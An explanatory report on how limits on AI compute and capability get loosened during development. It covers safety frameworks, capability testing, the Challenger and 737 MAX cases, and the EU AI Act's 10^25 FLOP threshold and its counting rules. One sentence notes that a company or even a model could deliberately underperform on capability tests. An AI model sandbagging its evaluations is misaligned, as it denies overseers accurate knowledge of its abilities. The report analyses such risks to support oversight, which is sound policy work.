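# How limits on AI compute and capability are loosened while a system is being developed

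## Compute and capability limits, and what counts as loosening them

Governments and AI companies set limits on AI systems before anyone has built them. A law may regulate every model whose training takes more than a stated amount of computation. A company may promise stronger protections for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. The people who control such a limit sometimes loosen it while a model is still in development. For example, the AI company Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed one of the company's security standards. The standard no longer covered theft by staff who have, or can request, access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Eight days after the change, the company announced that it had applied the standard to Claude Opus 4, its first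 model to get it, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*.

This sort of loosening counts as threshold drift when it happens without the scrutiny that the original limit received, whether in one step or many. Two dates alone are not enough to determine whether the May 2025 change was threshold drift.

### Thresholds, triggers and caps

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Nearly all of these are operations on numbers with a decimal point, each called a FLOP. (FLOP/s measures a chip's speed.) US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act sets one of 10^25.

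Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and an outsider, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check it. But compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause. In their view, it should therefore decide which models get a closer look, but generally not which protections those models need.

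A capability threshold is a described ability that triggers a duty once a model has it or may have it. Most capability thresholds appear in frontier safety frameworks, the policies developers publish to state their thresholds and the safeguards each one requires (misuse filters, monitoring, security for model weights). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "if-then commitments" for this arrangement, in which the developer takes a step it named beforehand if a model reaches the ability. A limit could also apply directly to estimated risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as tools with different purposes, with compute the furthest removed from actual risk. Risk is the underlying concern, but nobody can yet estimate it well enough to base a rule on it.

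A threshold can be a trigger, which imposes duties on a developer but lets it continue. It can also be a cap, which the developer may not pass at all or may pass only after meeting some condition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains both. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI may keep developing such a model, but it has committed to adding security controls and, before release, protections against misuse. A model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI has committed to halting further development at that level until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

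A trigger becomes a cap whenever the developer cannot perform the duty attached to it. Under Anthropic's Version 2.2, a model that crossed certain capability thresholds needed a package of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). If Anthropic did not have the security part in place, it had to pause the training of any model of equal or greater capability until it did. A developer can therefore loosen this kind of limit by raising the threshold, or by keeping the threshold and weakening the duty. Anthropic did the latter in May 2025.

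### Counting training compute

In a dense model every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word). For such a model the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the two passes that training makes over each token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. The estimate leaves out some smaller computations, such as part of the work of relating the tokens of a long text to one another. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

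A dense model with 150 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need an estimated 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Heim and Koessler put the output of a single Nvidia A100 chip at about 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week at its rated speed. At that speed, training the example model would take one chip a little under 50,000 weeks, or 5,000 chips about ten weeks. It would take longer in practice, since chips rarely run at their rated speed.

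There is no standard method of counting, as Heim and Koessler acknowledge. They add that the exact details are not critical while the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That seems right for the industry as a whole and much less right for one model close to a line. After the main run, known as pre-training, developers train a model further to make it more useful. Heim and Koessler would leave this later work out of the count; it usually came to about 1% of pre-training compute, and to about 14% in the largest case they knew of, a small robotics model aside. A recital of the EU's AI Act points towards including it. Add 14% to the example model and the total becomes 1.03 × 10^25, just over the European line. The model is the same either way. (Those percentages date from 2024. Developers have since put far more compute into the later stages, so the choice matters more than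 it did.)

### Judging a capability

Deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold takes human judgment. OpenAI begins with automated tests that stand in for the real ability, and for each test it sets in advance a score that would indicate the model may have crossed the threshold. If the results leave doubt, a "deep dive" can follow, in which human experts probe the model or outside laboratories run studies. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs all the evidence, including how far it trusts the tests, and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the decision.

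Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes the same kind of process applied to a real model. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Testers examined snapshots of the model from various points in training, including versions without harmlessness training, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. The evidence included automated tests, probing by outside experts, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance on a stand-in for a dangerous task. One internal team wrote up the findings and another criticised them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, made the final decision.

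Anthropic still had not determined that Opus 4 had the weapons-related ability, but it could not rule this out. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it, so Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a precaution. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not exclude a crossing. In practice, then, developers often have to decide how much doubt should count as a crossing, and reasonable people under deadline pressure can persuade themselves to accept too much.

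Heim and Koessler list further weaknesses in capability tests. Proving that an ability is absent is hard. Small changes in prompt wording can shift a score considerably. A company can choose which tests to run, and a company or even a model could deliberately underperform on them. Each of these weaknesses can also loosen a limit without any change to its text.

### Where in development a limit bites

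Only a compute threshold can apply at the planning stage, because a capability test needs a model to test. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers rely on compute mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance, though imperfectly. Executive Order 14110 accordingly covered planned training runs as well as those already under way.

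During training, a developer can test snapshots and stop if the results call for it. OpenAI's halt at the Critical level applies here, as did the training pause in Anthropic's Version 2.2. Internal use comes next, and is easy to overlook because no customer has seen the model yet. But staff are using it, perhaps on the company's own code and servers, and thieves can already steal its weights. If a model reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity, the company has committed to guard against misalignment (the model acting on aims its developers did not intend) before deploying it internally on a large scale. Release is the last stage, when safeguards against misuse by customers are required.

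Limits are harder to comply with when they take effect later in development. A developer can shrink a planned training run with little loss. A few weeks before launch, it has already spent heavily on training, has a finished model and a set of test results, and knows exactly which requirement is blocking the launch.

### Telling drift from justified revision

Some loosened limits deserved to be loosened. Four questions help to sort the cases:

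1. Does the same system now face weaker duties?
2. Did the change come after the people making it knew the results?
3. Who approved it?
4. Did they publish it, with reasons?

One can check whether duties have weakened by applying the old text and then the new to the same system. Zhu (2026) did something close to this in *Silent Revision*, tracing each commitment in seven developers' safety frameworks from one version to the next. A change counted as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strongly the text binds them, what they disclose or what follows from a result. Of 306 such changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a non-binding section. That percentage excludes the 173 new commitments the developers added. It is best read as approximate, because language models did much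 of the coding and no person other than Zhu coded independently.

Some changes are hard to classify with this test. Google DeepMind once defined its threshold for models that speed up AI research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" the pace of 2020–2024. A later version still referred to acceleration but dropped the figure and changed the baseline to "historical rates". A system that doubled the pace would have met the old description, but readers could disagree about whether it meets the new one.

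Timing matters because someone who has seen the results can fit the limit to them. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 60% on a test of dangerous capability, its new model scores 64%, and the developer then raises the limit to 70%. The right limit may have been 70% all along. Test results are one of the main ways people learn that a limit was badly set, so a late change does not prove bad faith. But an outsider cannot tell from the new number alone whether the developer learned something or just wanted to launch, so it matters more how the change was approved and whether it was published.

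Approval should be judged by whether anyone without a stake in the launch had to agree. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and also decides whether a model launches. A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Under Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer interpreted the policy and also approved training and release decisions under it. Both arrangements are very different from a legislature amending its own statute in public.

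Publication can be partial. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers against 65 criteria and found, in Zhu's summary, that an outsider without a changelog (a dated list of changes) cannot tell adaptation from weakening. Telling them apart can be hard even with a changelog or an announcement. Across the eight revisions for which developers had published some account, Zhu found that the accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes. That figure includes changes for which the account gave the general area but not the direction or substance; without them, it is 30%.

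In one small case, the answers point in different directions. The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public log of its policy's history (Anthropic, 2026) records that the company finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months, so its models could go longer between tests. Making this change after missing a deadline looks bad, but Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself and gave a reason, that rushed testers bring out less of what a model can do. Readers may find the reason weak, but they can dispute it because it is public.

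### Six routes

Limits loosen in at least six ways:

- Amending the text: the rule-maker rewrites the threshold or the duty attached to it.
- Reading it differently: the words stay, and someone gives them a narrower meaning.
- Changing the measurement: the developer counts compute another way, or picks other tests, and the model lands below the line.
- Moving the system to another category: a new model becomes, say, an "update" to an old one, and different rules apply.
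- Waiving the limit: someone with authority permits the next step although the limit still stands and the developer has not met it.
- Delaying or not enforcing it: the duty starts later than planned, or nobody acts when a developer breaks it.

Renegotiation is when the rule-maker and the companies it binds agree on a change, and it can end in any of the six. Only an amendment is sure to change the document's text. Zhu's method compares texts, so it will miss a waiver, a quiet reinterpretation or a swapped test unless someone also edits the wording. There could be much more loosening than any comparison of versions can detect.

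### Why limits have to move at all

People who set limits on a new technology are mostly guessing. Heim and Koessler point out that regulators chose their compute thresholds because models above them might be dangerous, without knowing that they were. A lower threshold covers more harmless models but misses fewer dangerous ones. If regulators started with a cautiously low threshold, we should expect it to rise as people learn which models are safe.

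There are also reasons to lower the threshold, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, for example, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 2.5 × 10^24 in two years. A fixed threshold of 10^25 would no longer cover it, so the limit would have loosened without anyone changing it. Yet the same progress lets more small companies and universities train models above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if one worries about the burden on them and on the regulator. Heim and Koessler leave this dilemma unresolved. They add that the right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society has learned to defend itself, neither of which is related to compute. Both Executive Order 14110 and the AI Act provided for updating their thresholds.

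Capability thresholds are, if anything, more likely to need correction than compute limits, because they describe abilities that no model has yet shown and assign safeguards that may not exist. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ninth version in under three years. When it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) cited what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Some loosening is even part of the original design. Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 provisionally and reserved the right to remove or adjust those protections if further study showed that the model was below the threshold. Doing so would weaken the duties for the same system after the results were in, but it would still follow the policy as written. A limit that nobody is allowed to correct also carries a risk, since a developer who thinks it absurd will be tempted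 to get round it with a convenient reading or test.

All this makes Zhu's 75% harder to interpret. Cautious early commitments, honestly corrected over time, might also weaken more often than they strengthened. The difference in visibility is harder to attribute to learning. On the strict count, the developers' own accounts failed to identify 70% of the weakened, removed or relocated commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. A developer with a good reason for relaxing a commitment would presumably want to point out the change and explain it. Zhu does not infer intent from the gap, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply be more interested in what they have added.

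## Two engineering cases with full investigations: the space shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX

Outsiders can see from the published versions of a limit that it was loosened, but not who knew about it or how they justified it. Finding that out takes internal memos, test results and signed approvals, which outsiders have rarely had from an AI company. They have had such records for two engineering programmes, the space shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard.

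The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), often called the Rogers Commission, asked NASA for every document about the shuttle's boosters. More than 122,000 pages ended up in the National Archives, where later researchers could check the commission's work. Congressional staff obtained an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and others for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

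### A backup seal that might not work

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments, which crews joined at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings sealed each of these "field joints" against burning gas, with the second as a backup. At ignition, the pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap and close it. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected the joint to tighten under pressure. In a 1977 test it opened instead, by up to 52 thousandths of an inch, which could leave the backup ring out of contact with the surface it had to seal. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected in several memos, but Thiokol kept disputing the measurements.

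NASA already had a limit that covered this. Under a June 1977 requirement, nearly every subsystem had to be "fail-safe", meaning that one failure must not prevent the mission from ending successfully. In November 1980 NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R (R for redundancy), meaning that its complete failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. NASA conceded in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum expected pressure. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme at the time of the accident, told the commission that he would have classified the joint as Criticality 1, a part with no backup.

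In November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring by 53 thousandths of an inch, the first such damage in flight. Nobody reported this at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. More tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that the backup ring could fail, and on 17 December they reclassified the joint as Criticality 1.

The fail-safe rule required a backup, so a part without one needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two officials told the commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied it. Glynn Lunney, then the programme manager, said he had assumed that the backup would work except when the parts fitted together unusually badly. That assumption appeared in neither the waiver nor the new classification.

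The December change made the joint's label stricter, but a separate document, the waiver, removed the label's main consequence. Anyone who compared the two versions of the list, as Zhu compared AI developers' safety frameworks, would have seen the stricter label but not the waiver. Many people did not even take in the new label. The Presidential Commission found that Marshall's problem-tracking system still listed the joint as 1R five weeks after the accident.

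### Six waivers, and a seventh flight

Damage to the field joints became common in 1984. Only one field joint had been damaged in the first nine flights, but more than half of the later flights had erosion or escaping gas in at least one. NASA and Thiokol judged this acceptable because they calculated that gas could erode at most 90 thousandths of an inch of a ring, and a ring had still sealed in a laboratory test with 95 thousandths missing.

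That is a margin of about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, later told the commission the margin was a factor of two and a half. He was comparing the worst damage to a field joint in flight, 53 thousandths, with a newer test in which a ring had sealed with 125 thousandths gone. Both comparisons use real figures, but they give very different impressions of how safe the joint was.

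One of NASA's precautions may have made things worse. Before each flight, technicians checked the seals by forcing air into the joints. They raised the pressure over time because the heat-resistant putty in the joints could hide a leaking ring at lower pressures. The air also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the ring. The share of flights with damage to the boosters' nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% after the first pressure increase, and to 88% after the second. Engineers on both sides knew about the holes but kept the higher pressure to be sure the rings sealed.

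After a flight in April 1985, inspectors found that the first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed. That ring had lost 171 thousandths of an inch, against a predicted maximum of 70, and the backup ring had lost 32, against a prediction of 4. In July, Mulloy put a "launch constraint" on the shuttle, a status NASA used for safety problems serious enough to justify not launching. According to a 1980 Marshall letter, a constraint stood until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient grounds to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight.

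Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. He told the Presidential Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data at the readiness review and checking that the damage was still within their experience. This test was weaker than the one in the letter, because damage could be expected on every flight and still pass if it was no worse than before. Mulloy had imposed the constraint himself and was also the person responsible for declaring the boosters ready.

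The managers above him did not know. NASA's rules required project offices to report launch constraints to the next level up, but Marshall did not. In 1983 NASA had also stopped requiring Marshall to pass on most other flight-safety problems, to streamline the system. The Presidential Commission found no mention of the O-rings in several inches of readiness paperwork for Challenger.

Challenger was the seventh flight under the constraint. Mulloy testified that he had waived it again, but the commission found no record of this waiver, or even of a constraint on that flight. In December 1985 Marshall had asked Thiokol to help close long-open problems. Thiokol recommended closing this one, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. When the commission's chairman asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, someone at Marshall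 marked the problem as closed. Mulloy and a colleague called that entry an error.

Even an intact constraint might not have saved Challenger, because it applied to the nozzle joints and the joint that failed was a field joint. When the commission asked Mulloy why he had not constrained both kinds of joint, he said he had not really thought about it, then tried to reconstruct his reasons.

The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the coldest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was far colder. Thiokol's managers overruled them after a long teleconference with Marshall, and nobody told the top shuttle managers about the objection. The participants had compared temperatures only among flights with O-ring damage, and saw no pattern. With the undamaged flights included, 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage, as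 did all 4 at 63°F or below, and Challenger's joint temperature was 31°F.

### Normalization of deviance

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette because each safe return became a reason to lower the standard a little. The sociologist Diane Vaughan writes in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that she started from a similar view. She wanted a case of organisational misconduct, and NASA seemed ideal because of its tight schedule and apparent rule violations. A little over a year into the work, she checked three of the most controversial decisions against NASA's procedures and found that all three had followed the rules.

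She found instead a pattern she calls the normalization of deviance. Each round began with a sign of danger, such as a burnt ring. NASA formally acknowledged the problem, engineers analysed it, and managers formally accepted the risk and launched. When the shuttle came back, the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next damage. Nobody had to decide to abandon the original expectation that gas would never touch the rings, because they only ever decided whether each flight was much worse than the last.

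At NASA, according to Vaughan, managers and engineers mostly agreed with each other, used the official procedures and signed the forms. Deliberate rule-breakers, by contrast, know the standard and hide the breach. Vaughan writes that a waiver was a signed document showing that the rules for exceptions had been followed, whereas the commission took "waive" to mean something like "ignore". Phrases such as "acceptable risk" were standard in the paperwork for every part of the shuttle, because NASA regarded the whole vehicle as experimental.

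She gives three causes that worked together. People came to share the belief that the damage was tolerable, budgets and schedules made compromises on safety feel normal, and information was lost as it moved up the hierarchy, which she calls structural secrecy. Before one flight in 1985, the managers at Marshall saw an 18-page analysis that named cold as a concern. The version at the top-level review was one page long and didn't mention cold.

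The commission's account holds up better on launch constraints. Marshall did break the rule about reporting them upwards, and Mulloy's reading of a constraint is hard to reconcile with the 1980 letter. But Vaughan studied the records for years, while the commission had only a few months, and she found gaps in its evidence. Of the 15 working engineers in the teleconference, the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. If Vaughan's account is right, the problem is also harder to fix. NASA could punish managers for cheating, but if they were following procedure, an inspector who checked only for missing signatures would have found little wrong with most of these decisions.

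Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the Challenger launch, disliked Vaughan's theory and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." But a later accident supported it. In 2003 falling foam damaged the wing of another shuttle, Columbia, which broke up on re-entry, and the investigators' findings were similar to those on Challenger. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, in Columbia Magazine, recounts that a woman at a NASA lunch told Vaughan in tears that she couldn't believe "we did this again".

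The shuttle's managers loosened limits by three of the six routes. They waived the fail-safe rule and then the constraint, they read "constraint" as a call for discussion, and they changed the standard for acceptable damage. A running list sent to the people who approved launches would have exposed all this. It would have recorded every waiver for the joint, who signed it and why, and the damage predicted and found on each flight. NASA already had most of this information. Marshall's head of quality assurance told the Presidential Commission that "the data just jumps off the page at you" once it is assembled.

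### MCAS: a function that outgrew its safety analysis

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and was under pressure to limit costs and stay on schedule. The new, larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some situations, so Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

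MCAS became more powerful during development. Boeing first intended it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016, after flight tests, engineers extended it to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. According to press reports in 2019, the safety analysis that Boeing gave the FAA listed a maximum movement of 0.6 degrees for each activation, but the finished aircraft allowed 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it, so the total movement could be larger.

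The 0.6-degree limit on MCAS was an assumption used to assess how dangerous a malfunction would be, not a regulatory cap, and the assessment needed redoing once the figure changed. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing the change. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training did not.

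Boeing had a commercial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous, because it wanted airlines to be able to move their existing 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing planned to downplay MCAS, and references to it were removed from the material for pilots. Boeing still counted on pilots to deal with any malfunction, including pilots who had never heard of the software. In one test, the committee reports, a scenario lasting about ten seconds was "catastrophic" for Boeing's own test pilot.

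The first 737 MAX to crash was a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. A faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. The same fault had occurred on the same aircraft the day before, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and saved the flight by telling the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log afterwards but did not mention cutting the power, so the next crew did not know about it. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off.

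### Boeing staff as the regulator's eyes

The FAA authorises manufacturers to run units whose employees do some of the compliance checks on a new airliner for the agency. There is a decent case for this, since the FAA could hardly employ enough specialists to check everything itself, and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. But Boeing paid these employees and controlled their careers. House investigators called this "conflicted representation". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists it as one of five main factors, along with production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight.

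Delegation can weaken a review even when each employee is honest. The FAA decides what to examine closely based partly on what the company tells it. If a function looks minor at the start, the agency may leave its review to the company, and then the agency has fewer people who could notice when the function becomes significant.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reached much the same conclusion in October 2019. It reported that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Boeing's certification documents had not treated MCAS as one complete function, and the panel saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf.

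The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further and blamed the FAA's failures on "regulatory capture", meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. Democratic staff wrote that report, so its harsher language deserves some caution. Its main factual findings are harder to dismiss, because the international panel had found the same weaknesses in the review of MCAS. If the House investigators are right about concealment, Vaughan's theory fits Boeing less well than it fits NASA, because people who withhold information from a regulator presumably know that it matters.

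Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as proof that the regulations were broken. Compliance also explains why nobody could have found the loosening by reading the regulations. The limits were loosened in two ways. First, the FAA certified the MAX on an amended certificate, as the twelfth derivative of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967, and a derivative can keep some older features that a new design could not. Second, the FAA based its assessment on an earlier, weaker version of MCAS. A dated log of every change to MCAS, compared with the version the FAA had last reviewed, would have shown the difference.

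### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires something close to such a log. Airliner manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, and must report later changes that would materially alter what they told it. The FAA must set milestones during certification at which it checks whether a system has changed enough to count as new or unusual.

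The act also kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The FAA must approve each company employee who acts on its behalf. These employees may talk to FAA staff directly, and supervisors may not legally interfere with their work. Before the FAA delegates certain safety findings, it must review the assumptions about how pilots will react.

Congress soon loosened another part of the act, which barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after 27 December 2022. Boeing was still trying to certify two more versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, which lacked one. That month Congress lifted the deadline for aircraft already being certified, and in exchange required safety improvements across the MAX family. The change came late and helped one company with specific aircraft. But the body that had set the limit changed it by a public vote, with written conditions,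 which was a much sounder process than the one behind the shuttle's waivers.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Engineers in both programmes could measure what they were arguing about, such as how many thousandths of an inch a burnt ring had lost or how many degrees a stabiliser moved. People at NASA could dispute what a loss of 171 thousandths meant for the next flight, but not that it was more than 70. AI developers can count training compute, but they have no comparable measure of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so it would be harder to prove that a capability threshold had been loosened.

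Aviation also has outside regulators. The FAA had to certify the MAX before it could carry passengers in the United States, and grounded it after the second crash. No regulator with equivalent powers enforces an AI company's voluntary safety policy.

The shuttle is a closer match here, because NASA largely policed itself. It set the requirements, granted the exceptions and approved the launches. The Presidential Commission found that safety offices at two NASA centres reported to the managers whose work they were meant to check. An advisory panel created by Congress reviewed the programme but could not stop a launch, and the commission found no sign that the panel had ever looked at the details of the booster joint.

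## The European Union's 10^25 training-compute threshold

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the legal power to demand documents from an AI developer, test its models and order it to take one off the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, along with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

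The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU has not changed that threshold since it passed the act in 2024. But which models it covers also depends on how developers count compute, who does the training, and how capable a model can be made with a given amount of compute. All of these can change while a model is in development.

### What the act presumes above 10^25

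A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. The act applies stricter rules to a class of models "with systemic risk", meaning roughly that the abilities of the most advanced models could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its abilities or impact are equivalent. The act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

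A company may train and sell a model above the threshold, but it must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were developing at the time. It adds that this class of models may change as the technology advances and society adapts to it.

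The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute.

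### Notifying the Commission, and arguing back

Article 52 requires a provider, the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate chips to a large training run well in advance, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tells providers to estimate the total compute before the main run begins. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 has to keep monitoring, since later training could take the model over the threshold. The notice must state the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it.

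In the same notice, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit test scores, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

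An accepted argument can therefore free a provider from the duties attached to a model after the model's results are known. An outside body makes this decision, gives its reasons and can reverse it later. If the provider made the decision, it would look like threshold drift. The procedure is weaker on publication, since the guidelines describe giving reasons to the provider but don't mention publishing them.

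Providers should also find the argument easier to win over time, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice and says it has no fixed level of ability in mind. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was close to the most advanced models in 2023 but would probably be well behind today's.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. This timetable was in the original act, so it is not a loosening. The guidelines leave more room for loosening with models that were already in training or planned in August 2025. The Commission invited developers who expected difficulties to tell it how and when they would comply, and promised "particular consideration" to those releasing their first model in the class. That is reasonable help for newcomers, but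 outsiders might never learn what a company and the regulator agreed.

### What developers have to count

Heim and Koessler would leave training after the main run out of the count. The European Commission includes it. As a general rule, providers should count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Counted | Need not be counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that adjusts the model's parameters | Training helper models, such as one that scores the model's answers |
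| Generating private synthetic data (text or other data made by an AI model), including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a "parent" model that this one learns to imitate, a method called distillation |

Providers may also leave out safety tests, and experiments that only teach their staff better methods.

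Most of the exceptions are reasonable. For example, developers often cannot tell public synthetic data from the rest of the internet, so they would struggle to count the compute behind it. The exception for distillation is harder to defend, because a small model can get much of its ability from its parent model. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent and distil it into a model that stays far below the threshold, because the parent's training compute would not count towards the smaller model. The parent would be in the stricter class if the company put it on the market.

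The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it can amend or withdraw them itself. It has said that the list of exceptions may change as technology evolves.

The Commission has already changed one compute threshold. Its guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The consultation draft had a lower figure, which the Commission raised after concluding that several of the models it had used as examples were academic or non-profit research projects, unlike the models the act was meant to cover. It explained the change in a footnote, before the duties applied to anyone, so this looks like a justified revision.

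### One model on both sides of the line

Take a dense model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, its training compute is:

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 10% below the threshold. Now suppose that 225 billion of the training tokens were synthetic. The developer had an older model of the same size write 2.25 trillion tokens, kept the best tenth and threw the rest away. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so this step took:

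2 × (3 × 10^11) × (2.25 × 10^12) = 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 15% of the main run. Whether the model crosses the threshold now depends entirely on the counting rule:

| Rule for synthetic data | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Count only the samples kept | 9.135 × 10^24 | No |
| Count every sample generated | 1.035 × 10^25 | Yes |

The Commission chose the last rule for private data, so this developer must notify the Commission. If the data were publicly accessible, the first rule would apply. It is unclear whether a developer could get under the threshold by publishing its own dataset, and the Commission might well object, given its reason for the exception. If the Commission decided to exempt discarded samples, the model would leave the stricter class without any change to Article 51.

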